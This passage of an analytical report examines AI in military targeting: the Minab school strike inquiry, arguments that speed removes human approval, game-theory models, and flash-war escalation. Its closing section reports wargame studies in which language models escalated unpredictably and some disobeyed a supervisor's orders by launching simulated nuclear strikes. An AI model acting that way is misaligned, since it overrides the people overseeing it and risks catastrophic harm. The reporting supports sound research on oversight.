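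Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had received warnings and approved the strikes anyway, and two said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform that staff use to develop targets. The alerts reportedly warned commanders that the intelligence was old and needed another check, but nobody has reported an alert that identified the building as a school.

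A three-star officer usually approves a target after legal review, but it is not publicly known who approved this one. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, so no pilot was overhead to notice children in the yard.

The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45 a.m., but a teacher who survived remembered the first missile hitting at about 11:16. The war had begun that morning, and the school was sending its pupils home. Many parents had half an hour's notice or less. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff moved a group of children to the prayer room after the first missile, and that the second one hit that area.

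The death toll is now fairly certain. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. In April, the local prosecutor revised the Iranian count from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. The figure of 175 that American senators were still using in July comes from early reports in Iranian state media.

### The unpublished inquiry

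The Pentagon's investigation has been nearly finished for most of the year. Cooper told Congress on May 19 that it was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Senators then tried to withhold much of Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed over the report, according to the Associated Press (2026).

On October 15, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the November 3 elections. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg also described the report's conclusions, which cited flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings by November 26, according to Newsweek, and no release has been reported since.

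CNN's sources also said that DIA analysts almost always study all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike to establish what happened, but that by early July nobody had ordered such a review for Minab. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and was taking so long because the failures went back years and involved several layers. One of the sources said that both could have been done at the same time.

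The official's explanation is less reassuring because, according to the same sources, Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned from interviews. The same database presumably held other old records, and commanders who were still bombing Iran could have used the findings to avoid similar mistakes.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and judged the failure to update the database to be worse than "mere negligence", according to Crust News. The State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible.

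### Three explanations

One explanation is that the record would have misled any staff, with or without AI. Former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that people were to blame. Newser's summary of their account says analysts overlooked changes in the satellite images or never entered them in the databases. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the early speculation about AI "turned out to be wrong". This explains how the error arose, but less convincingly why it remained until February. If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew that the records were unreliable, and current images would have shown a walled-off building with a playground.

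A second explanation is that the pace left no time to check. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have received a new review because of the speed and scale of the operation. Another said the number of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts.

However, planners could have checked the list before the war. The school was a fixed building already on it, and the United States and Israel chose when the war began. If an analyst needed two hours to compare an old record with recent images and reports, 50 analysts could check a thousand records in a 40-hour week. The real list may have been several times longer, and experienced analysts are scarce, so the check might have taken a month or forced planners to drop some targets. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that the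 use of outdated intelligence shows that the military did not take all of them.

The third explanation, over-reliance on AI, has the least public evidence. It depends mainly on Bloomberg's description of a report that almost nobody outside the Pentagon has read. That description still deserves some weight, because the Pentagon has invested heavily in Maven and has little reason to blame it without cause. "Overreliance on AI" could refer to several failures. Staff may have accepted a target because the software ranked it highly, or assumed that the software had already checked the record. They may also have relied on a vision model's reading of old images, which would not have involved Claude.

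AI could also have contributed without making any mistake. If a headquarters uses software to plan strikes much faster but doesn't add people to check the underlying records, more old errors will reach the approval stage each day. In that case the second and third explanations are largely the same. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven early on, told the Post that feeding a model accurate, current data had always been the biggest challenge, and that a faster war needs checks that can catch bad targets.

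The Pentagon probably already has most of the evidence needed to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Records that would mislead anyone | Analysts with ample time and the same sources also approve the target | They quickly find the school in current images |
| Too little time | Staff caught similar errors in the records they had time to recheck | Staff had free time before the war, or checked other old records just as poorly |
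| Over-reliance on AI | Reviewers did fewer checks on targets that Maven had suggested or ranked highly | The school was in the strike plan before anyone used Maven on it, and Maven's output played no part in its approval |

The logs should also show when each warning appeared, who dismissed it and what that person had open on the screen. Comparing the file with those for other targets would be especially useful, because a single file can't show whether reviewers treated the software's suggestions differently from analysts' suggestions.

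On the public evidence, a faulty record and commanders' decision not to recheck it explain the strike reasonably well. AI may have made that decision more tempting, but nobody has shown that the outcome would have been different without it. Lawfare published a similar argument, that the underlying problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it used AI.

### Approval at Minab

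Cooper may well be right that humans make the final decision, but that did not protect the school. On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Minab strike supports that warning, but the speed of AI targeting does not quite explain the failure, because the American military had about a decade to find out that the building was a school.

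The failure also differs from that of the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name. If CNN's account is correct, senior commanders in the Iran campaign knew the records were old and had the authority to hold the strikes until someone checked them, but accepted the risk for a whole group of targets at once. The Israeli army reportedly did much the same when it accepted Lavender's error rate. A more attentive officer at the final approval might have helped, but only if that officer could have delayed a strike that senior commanders wanted.

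Commanders reportedly skipped a check, so the case provides little evidence about how well that check works or whether people can oversee targeting at this pace. It also does not establish an error rate. One school among 5,500 targets is a minimum, since the White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military one while journalists documented damage to civilian facilities. Without an independent review of a random sample of the strikes, nobody can say whether AI-assisted targeting in Iran was more or less accurate than targeting in earlier wars.

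Some people have concluded that the military needs more AI. The Decoder reports that AI is supposed to close the gaps between databases that the inquiry exposed. Software that searched all of them might have found the analyst's 2019 note, and software that compared old images with new ones might have flagged the playground. Both would be useful, but the existing software reportedly warned commanders that the records were out of date, and they went ahead.

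A more promising change would be for the software to block any strike based on an outdated record until a named analyst had rechecked the site, and to require any commander who overrode the block to record a reason. According to CNN's sources, such a strike could proceed unless someone acted on the warning. With the block in place, the campaign would have hit fewer targets on its first day, but how many fewer is unknown because the Pentagon has not disclosed how many of that day's targets carried a warning.

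## Does speed force humans out of decisions?

Blocking strikes on outdated records would have cost the American campaign some of its first-day targets. Some officials and analysts expect armed forces to resist checks of this kind and eventually to drop human approval altogether, because war is becoming too fast for it. Their argument has five premises:

1. The side that decides faster gains an advantage.
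2. The human is the slowest step in the decision.
3. Rivals will remove that step.
4. A side that does not follow them will lose.
5. No agreement can be trusted to stop this.

If all five premises are true of a military task, people will probably stop making the decisions in it, even if nobody wanted that. But the premises can be true of one task and false of another.

### Where the argument comes from

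*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes Robert Work, who promised in March 2016, as deputy defense secretary, that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only against things faster than human reactions, such as cyberattacks. But Work added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then have to decide how to compete.

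In a 2017 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, retired Marine general John Allen and technology executive Amir Husain went further, using the word "hyperwar" for a conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the OODA loop. People would set broad goals, and machines would make thousands of individual decisions without further input. Allen and Husain expected the side whose machines act with more autonomy to have "the decisive edge." They also pointed out that people tire, while software can be copied onto cheap hardware to make as many decisions as a commander needs.

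Allen and Husain illustrate the idea with two fictional attacks on American destroyers. In the first, a drone swarm overwhelms the crew within minutes and the captain abandons ship. In the second, set in May 2027, the ship's software detects a cyberattack, infers that a swarm will follow and sounds the alarm. The captain, not the software, then releases a battery of autonomous defensive drones with a sweep of the hand, and the ship survives. Afterwards the captain reflects that nearly every human step had put the ship at risk. The stories are not evidence for the argument, since Allen and Husain chose both endings.

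Similar ideas were circulating in China. In a 2017 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Elsa Kania found that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, expected a battlefield "singularity", the point at which human minds can no longer keep up with combat. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, also uses the term. In *Hyperwar*, a book extract, he describes tactics changing until people cannot follow them. In an interview with Rodriguez, he said that militaries do not necessarily want to take humans out of the loop, but that competition pushes them toward it.

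Altmann and Sauer accept much of this reasoning and conclude that governments should ban such weapons before the race starts. Horowitz is less sure where speed leads. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster.

American officials now use the argument to explain policy. In his January AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins". He told staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate subcommittee that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries might do and partly because of lessons from Iran. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55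 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael mentioned a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch.

Hegseth and Michael are talking about different kinds of speed. Hegseth's strategy mostly concerns how quickly the department adopts software. It calls for monthly reports on "deployment velocity" and for new AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. A headquarters could meet that deadline and still have an officer examine every strike. Michael's interceptor leaves almost no time for an officer to do anything. The five premises concern the speed of decisions in battle, so the push to adopt software quickly does not by itself support them. But it can weaken oversight in another way, because a 30-day deadline leaves little time for testing.

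### What a faster decision is worth

Faster decisions help when a target may move or a threat may strike first. Suppose a missile launcher will stay in a clearing for an hour, and a cruise missile needs 55 minutes to get there. Staff then have five minutes to decide. If they take 30 minutes, the missile arrives 25 minutes too late, but deciding in one second instead of one minute gains nothing. If the target is a bridge, the missile can still hit it after a 30-minute decision because the bridge doesn't move.

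A fight between two drone swarms differs from a bombing campaign because each side's move changes what the other should do next, so additional speed may always help. Allen and Husain's claim of a decisive edge fits a swarm fight much better.

Boyd, who is often cited in support of the first premise, stressed orientation as well as speed. Johnson (2022) uses this emphasis on orientation to criticize plans to automate the loop, arguing that human perception, emotion and rules of thumb matter in new and uncertain situations. A well-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose warning system reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and correctly reported a malfunction. Reading the screen faster would not have helped him, because his decision depended on knowing what an American attack would look like.

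A fast strike on the wrong target can also do more harm than a slow strike on the right one. Suppose software proposes 100 strikes, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. A review catches 8 of the wrong ones, but 20 of the 90 real targets escape during the review. The review is worthwhile if a wrong strike does more than 2.5 times (20/8) as much harm as a right strike does good. If the review is so slow that 72 of the real targets escape, a wrong strike would have to do more than nine times (72/8) as much harm as a right strike does good.

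The first ratio is easy to accept for a bombing campaign, where a strike on a school kills civilians and can lose a government allies and support at home. For a ship under missile attack, the second ratio may be too high, since each missile that gets through could sink the ship. The first premise is therefore true of some tasks, but the value of speed depends on how soon the target must be hit and how much harm a mistake would do.

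### Where the time goes

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology looked for the slow steps in planning the daily air tasking order and the supply of ammunition to artillery units. The stages of air planning that AI could speed up take about 60 of the 72 hours in the standard cycle. In both cases, they found that the main obstacle to faster planning was access to data. Much of the information the software would need is in files that individual units keep for themselves.

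They give the example of a target that requires four long-range missiles. The software finds a squadron with two pilots and two F-35s available, and each jet can carry two of the missiles. But it has no record of whether the pilots are qualified to use that weapon, so somebody has to call the squadron and ask. The person slowing the process in this case is only relaying information, so removing the officer who approves the strike would not make the call any shorter.

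Speeding up one step can also move the delay elsewhere. With faster targeting, artillery units run out of shells sooner, so the limit becomes how fast trucks can bring more. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a faster process rarely improves operations much unless the military also changes who decides, who checks and who oversees the work.

The second premise is much stronger in missile defense, where an officer's approval can use up most of the time available. Michael's interceptor is an extreme case. If it needed 60 of the 90 seconds to reach its target, 30 would remain to detect the launch, identify the missile and fire. SecurityWeek reports that Michael considers autonomy low-risk here because the fight takes place in space and a human operator might not be able to tell the objects apart. The danger to bystanders does seem low, but the system could mistake a satellite launch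 for a missile, and shooting down the rocket in peacetime would be a serious incident. Commanders could reduce that risk by switching on automatic mode only after other signs of an attack, which would leave the main decision to people who had hours to make it.

Jamming can cut an operator off from a drone even when the operator is quick enough to control it. Allen and Husain mentioned jamming in 2017 as a weakness of remotely piloted aircraft. Ukrainian crews get around much of the problem by choosing the target themselves and using terminal guidance to steer the drone through the last part of the attack. Jamming is a good reason to let a weapon finish an attack without a link, but a weaker reason to let it decide what to attack.

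Planned strikes on fixed targets, such as the school in Minab, usually leave enough time for a person to decide. If reviewers have only seconds for such a target, it is usually because commanders want to hit many targets and assign few reviewers.

In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Elise Annett (2026) of the National Defense University recommends command systems that exercise "human authority at machine speed". People would approve individual actions when the risk of escalation is high, supervise when events move faster, and shape the system's goals and thresholds throughout. This is sensible as long as nobody takes the phrase literally. People cannot think at machine speed, so when events move fastest, human authority consists of rules written beforehand, like the engagement rules that ships' crews load into Aegis.

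### What China and Russia are doing

The third premise is about what rivals will do, and most of the public evidence concerns China. Chinese planners divide their military modernization into three overlapping phases. The first added modern machinery, the second connected it with data networks, and the third, which they call "intelligentization", adds AI. Iida (2022) of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, who studied the Chinese debate, explains that in "intelligentized warfare" officers and machines would normally make decisions together. Unmanned systems would do most of the fighting, and people would withdraw from the front lines.

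The PLA is buying equipment for this kind of war. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, draws on CSET researchers' review of thousands of PLA procurement requests from the previous three years. It reports orders for prototypes that identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space, including drone swarms that coordinate their own attacks. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes requests for decision-support systems to speed up choices such as targeting. These requests show what the PLA wants, but they don't establish whether the products work or who approves their decisions.

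The PLA could be more willing than the American military to hand decisions to software, for two reasons. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and may be tempted to use AI in place of weak and inexperienced officers. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) notes that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around a lack of combat experience. It also finds a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated and what it expects from the technology. Neither motive has much to do with speed, so an army that distrusts its officers might hand over decisions even when it has plenty of time.

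Chinese military writers mostly argue for keeping people in charge. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* found that many, influenced by Marxist and Maoist teaching, believe humans will remain the decisive factor in war. They argue that machines lack human creativity and that war is ultimately about influencing a human enemy. Only a minority expected extreme speed and complexity to let machines replace people completely. In January 2025, *PLA Daily* favored a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

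*PLA Daily* has since warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. According to the *South China Morning Post*, its article said that this tendency could distort assessments and confirm a choice that a commander had already made. This is a risk even with a human in the loop, and it is greatest in an army whose officers are afraid to contradict their superiors.

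These articles are better evidence of policy than of practice. According to the translator's notes to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article from the same newspaper, editors check the newspaper's contents against military and party positions. An analyst for War on the Rocks counted how often the newspaper's articles left the final decision or responsibility to a human commander. Such counts help track the official line, but a unit commander under fire may not follow it. Kania judged in a 2017 report that the PLA, although probably concerned about controllability, might be less reluctant than the United States to take humans out of the loop.

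The United States and China also treat each other's progress as a reason to hurry. After the first weeks of the Iran campaign, *PLA Daily* urged faster adoption of AI. It called the campaign a "turning point" and the first time AI had been part of the entire cycle of operations (Liu, 2026). Chinese readers could also point to the Pentagon's 2027 budget request, which would raise funding for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion. American officials cite Chinese procurement in much the same way. Either side could become more willing to remove human approval without proof that the other has done so.

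The evidence on Russia is thinner. On the battlefield, it is mainly Ukraine's unconfirmed claim about the V2U drone. On nuclear weapons, Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that President Vladimir Putin described in 2018, but notes that experts dispute whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. He expects nuclear states to take more risks with automation if they doubt that their weapons would survive a first strike. If he is right, the rival most likely to remove people from decisions is the one that feels most vulnerable, which may not be the one with the best AI.

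The premise is partly true, because rivals are automating quickly and may already use some weapons that choose targets. But the public record does not show China or Russia removing human approval across a whole campaign.

### Why commanders keep people involved

If a rival removes people from decisions, other militaries do not necessarily have to do the same. Horowitz doubts that they would, mainly because "militaries want their systems to work". Armed forces test weapons strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI has been a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. A weapon that reacts in a tenth of a second but attacks the wrong vehicle is ineffective, regardless of the ethics. Allen and Husain's second destroyer wins because all its software works on first use in battle. A rival that removed people too early might have a faster but less effective force.

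The risk of friendly fire also gives militaries an incentive to keep people in the chain as a fail-safe. Altmann and Sauer warn that autonomous weapons could attack their own side faster than anyone could intervene. A Patriot battery's mistake in 2003 destroyed one aircraft, but a swarm that misclassified a type of friendly vehicle could attack every one it found before a commander had understood the first report. The CSET researchers similarly note that, for China, avoiding "drone fratricide" matters as much as the technical quality of the drones.

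*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that an enemy can also exploit a force's reliance on autonomy through poisoned data, deceptive inputs and electronic warfare. If an opponent discovers that a certain heat signature makes the force's drones attack, it can put that signature on decoys or on a bus. People are also easy to fool, but the same trick is less likely to work on every officer at once. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that a force that cuts its staff too far will struggle when the software fails.

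Political leaders have their own reasons to keep humans involved. Horowitz argues that they dislike limiting their options, because they want to control whether a conflict escalates. In 2016 the general in charge of American bombers said he liked having "the man in the loop" on the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions. In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Virginia Watson of the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies argues that deterrence requires adversaries to understand who decides and who has the authority to escalate. Watson expects the advantage to go to the force that can "decide faster without losing control" and can also slow itself down on purpose.

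These reasons are real, but organizations don't always act on them. American commanders had good reason, for the sake of reliability, to recheck their target records before the Iran campaign, but they reportedly didn't. Horowitz writes that early in the life of many technologies, people expect more than the technology can deliver and stop looking for its errors. He also suggests that political leaders may push a reluctant military to adopt AI because they expect wars at machine speed. Something like this may be happening in the Pentagon. Militaries use testing and evaluation to find out whether a system works, but according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers in that process as "operational risks".

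Two White House directives from June take a more cautious approach than earlier American policy, though they still seek faster AI adoption, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). One of them requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable to the commander's intent and controllable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

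A side that falls behind in decision speed can also respond without removing people from decisions. It can spread out its forces, harden its bases, use decoys or buy better sensors. Horowitz adds that AI can give people more time. If software detects a missile launch sooner, leaders have longer to think about how to respond.

### Whether an agreement could hold

The fifth premise is the hardest to dismiss, because autonomy is mostly software. Altmann and Sauer concede that a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may look identical and could differ only by a checkbox on a screen. No state would let foreigners inspect the code that runs its weapons. Even if one did, it could change the code back minutes after the inspectors left.

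Cold War arms agreements were easier to verify because both sides could count silos and launchers. Fear of accidental nuclear war helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defenses and to reduce missiles with several warheads. The agreements held for decades between governments that deeply distrusted each other, though the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after signing it.

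The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is a closer comparison. It prohibits one use of lasers and leaves all others legal, and governments agreed on it before such weapons were in wide use. Altmann and Sauer want a ban on autonomous weapons to work the same way, by regulating a practice instead of a technology. However, violations would be harder to prove, because a crater does not show whether a person chose the target, whereas blinded soldiers would be evidence that an army had used blinding lasers. Armies probably also had less to gain from blinding lasers than they now expect from autonomy.

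Altmann and Sauer propose to address the missing evidence with a "glass box" in each weapon, which would record the data passing between the weapon and its operators. If one state suspected another of breaking the rules, it could ask for the encrypted records to go to an international body. A state at war might refuse or hand over forgeries. The records also couldn't prove that an officer had thought about a target, though they could show how many seconds passed between the recommendation and the approval. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, still considers regulation imperative, arguing that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweigh its military benefits.

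An agreement short of a full ban can also be useful. Horowitz suggests one modeled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which states would tell each other where they deploy military systems that use machine learning. It would not need inspectors, because the states would mainly be trying to avoid accidents that none of them wanted.

### Two versions of the same choice

Game theory helps show how the premises fit together. Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to keep human approval for some kind of attack. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters at first.

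In this version, a state that removes approval alone gains a large advantage:

| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A removes approval** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps approval, A gets 4 by removing its own and 3 by keeping it. If B removes approval, A gets 1 by removing its own and 0 by keeping it. The same is true for B, so each side is better off removing approval whatever the other does. Both remove it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it. The speed argument describes this situation, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

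Now suppose that removing approval alone brings less than both sides keeping it, because the faster force makes more mistakes, hits its own troops or falls for decoys. Only one payoff changes, from 4 to 2:

| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A removes approval** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by keeping approval if B keeps it, but still does better by removing it if B removes it. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, and A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks that B will keep approval with probability *p*, keeping it is worth 3*p* to A on average, and removing it is worth *p* + 1. Keeping approval is therefore better when *p* is more than one half.

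In the stag hunt, information can be enough to keep human approval in place. If inspections, shared records or even consistent public statements convince each side that the other will probably keep it, neither has a reason to remove it. But if a false rumor convinces A that B has already removed it, A will do the same, and B will then have a good reason to follow.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains most by cheating on a rival that it trusts, so the states need a way to punish cheating as well as reassurance. If they face the same choice every year, each could remove human approval for good once it catches the other doing so. A cheater would then gain one point in the first year (4 instead of 3) and lose two points in every later year (1 instead of 3). If a state values next year's payoff at *w* times this year's, cheating brings no net gain when 2*w*/(1 − *w*) is at least 1, so *w*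 must be at least one third. If the cheater can collect the extra point for five years before anyone notices, *w* must be at least about 0.8. Even imperfect verification therefore helps, because catching a cheater sooner makes an agreement easier to sustain.

An agreement that works in peacetime is harder to keep in war, and it could fail just when the weapons are in use. A government that expects the next few weeks to decide its survival gives little weight to later years, and it can switch software in minutes.

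Which of the two tables is closer to reality depends mainly on how much a state gains by removing human approval while its rival keeps it, after its commanders account for the harm from errors, friendly fire and enemy deception. Allen and Husain's "decisive edge" implies a prisoner's dilemma, while Horowitz's doubts about reliability suggest a stag hunt. No public evidence settles which is right, because no war has yet tested a force without human approval against a similar force that kept it. As AI becomes more reliable, the gain from removing approval unilaterally may rise from 2 toward 4, so a stag hunt could become a prisoner's dilemma.

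The choice also depends on how badly a state fares if it alone keeps approval. If better sensors can make up for slower decisions and raise its payoff in that case from 0 to 0.5, keeping approval in the second table makes sense when *p* is above one third. If the payoff is more than 1, the state should keep approval whatever its rival does. That is plausible for planned strikes on fixed targets, where a few hours of checking does little harm, so those strikes may pose no dilemma.

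### What people gain from delegation

Both tables assume that the two states are worse off when both remove human approval, which is false for some tasks. If two navies let their ships shoot down incoming missiles automatically, the crews on both sides are safer, and neither navy has much reason to want the other to stop. If a rule required an officer to approve every shot, more sailors would probably die.

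Supporters of autonomous weapons hope the weapons could also protect civilians. As Altmann and Sauer summarize the case, a machine feels no fear or anger and has no instinct to preserve itself, so it could wait before returning fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Horowitz notes that tired, angry or badly trained people make mistakes that cost lives, and that algorithms might reduce these mistakes. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the machine recognizing civilians. Waiting makes a robot safer only if it uses the extra seconds to learn something that changes its decision. Altmann and Sauer quote critics who doubt that machines will be able to tell civilians from combatants in the foreseeable future.

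In headquarters, delegating work to AI could give people more time for difficult judgments. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that assigning aircraft and weapons to targets, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, might take a few hours with AI, including human review. Planners could use the ten or so hours saved to check whether old target records are still correct. They could also lock the target list later, so that it reflects newer intelligence.

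But commanders could just as easily use those hours to plan more strikes, or send the spare planners home. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list pressure to cut time and people as one risk of these systems, because leaders who see software move information quickly may underestimate how long judgment takes. To prevent this, a commander could reserve some of the saved hours for rechecking targets before anyone adds more strikes to the plan.

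## What happens when opposing systems react to each other

If two rival states remove human approval, their automated systems will react directly to each other. Some writers on military AI fear a "flash war", in which two such systems, each following sensible rules, respond to each other's moves faster than people can understand and stop them. Paul Scharre, who uses the term, compares it to the "flash crash" in American stock markets on May 6, 2010. No flash war is known to have happened, so the evidence comes from arithmetic, automated systems in business, and wargames in which AI models play opposing leaders.

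### How sensible rules escalate

Suppose two navies keep uncrewed boats near a disputed line at sea. To be safe, each navy's software keeps 20 percent more boats at the line than it detects on the other side. One navy moves up 10 boats. The other responds with 12, the first goes to a little over 14, and so on. Each response is 1.2 times as large as the one before, a ratio engineers call the gain. After ten responses, the number is 10 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 62 boats.

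To guard against surprise attacks, both navies also have a rule to open fire if more than 50 enemy boats are within range. The ninth response brings roughly 52 boats. If the boats are waiting nearby and each response takes 20 seconds, the shooting starts three minutes after the first move, too soon for an officer who needs five minutes to find out what is going on. If each response took an hour, the officer would have nine hours and could telephone the other side.

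This can happen even if neither navy wants superiority. Suppose each only tries to match the other, but their radars register some waves as boats, so each overcounts the other's fleet by 20 percent. The gain is still 1.2, and each navy sees the other building up for no apparent reason.

Whether the buildup continues depends on the product of the two sides' gains. If one navy responds with 1.2 times the force it sees and the other with 0.8 times, each full round multiplies the size of each force by 0.96, and the buildup slowly shrinks. The cautious navy can therefore stop the spiral by itself if it responds with less than about 83 percent (1/1.2) of what it sees. It will then be outnumbered at the line, which is a serious risk if the other side is planning an attack.

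Two booksellers' pricing programs set off a harmless escalation on Amazon in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that one program priced a textbook about flies at 0.9983 times the rival's price, to be slightly cheaper. The rival's program charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price, perhaps because its owner had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Each rule made business sense on its own, but together they raised the price by about 27 percent a round, to more than $23 million before anyone corrected it.

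Automated fighting has physical limits that price changes don't, because fleets run out of boats and missiles take time to fly. A clash is most likely to move faster than people can respond when the forces are already within range of each other, or when the moves are electronic, as in jamming and cyberattacks. Even then, it would not necessarily lead to war. After three minutes of shooting between uncrewed boats, the two governments would still have to decide whether to keep fighting, though each might have only its own system's record of who started it.

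### The crash of May 6, 2010

American regulators published a reconstruction of the flash crash that September. At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greek debt, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to a stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster.

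The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points at its lowest, about 9 percent, mostly within minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned and the futures began to recover, although some individual stocks kept falling and a few sold for a penny. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks, which pause trading when a price moves too far too quickly. Researchers still disagree about how much the one large seller contributed to the fall.

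The crash supports the basic idea of a flash war, because programs that each did what their owners had asked produced a result almost nobody wanted. A pause of only five seconds helped break the loop.

The loop is harder to stop in war than in a market. An exchange can halt all its traders at once, but nobody can halt both sides in a war, and a navy that pauses alone may be hit while it waits. Exchanges could also undo some of the damage by cancelling the worst trades, which is impossible once a ship has sunk. Falling prices attract bargain hunters, whose buying slows the fall, while losses in battle usually give the injured side a reason to hit back.

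A military can still limit this kind of escalation without the other side's cooperation. One of the two navies could forbid its software to send more than 20 boats without an officer's approval. The limit would take effect within two minutes. The other navy, still keeping its 20 percent margin, would settle at 24 boats, and neither side would reach the 50 that trigger shooting. However, an enemy who learns the limit can plan an attack around it.

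### Early wargames with language models

The boats' programmers could see the gain in the rule they wrote, but nobody can do that with a language model. Researchers instead have models play national leaders and record how they respond to each other.

Rivera and colleagues ran an influential study of this kind in 2024. In each simulation, copies of one model led eight invented countries through 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from messages and trade agreements to invasions and nuclear strikes. Another model described the consequences. Each simulation started either in calm or with an invasion or a cyberattack already under way. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a "base" version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

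Stanford HAI's policy brief *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reports that all five language models in the study escalated in ways that were hard to predict. But peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The study's best-known line, quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*, is "We have it! Let's use it", which the base version of GPT-4 wrote about nuclear weapons. A military would be unlikely to field a base model without further training, so the line is weak evidence about the products it might buy.

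Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate such teams in the same crisis. The game had no nuclear options. The models often made choices similar to the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted with changes to the scenario. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A planner who used such a model to predict how a particular enemy leader would react might therefore get much the same answer for any leader.

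In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 later models. Fujimoto and Benz report that some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes, and that better reasoning did not eliminate this behavior.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

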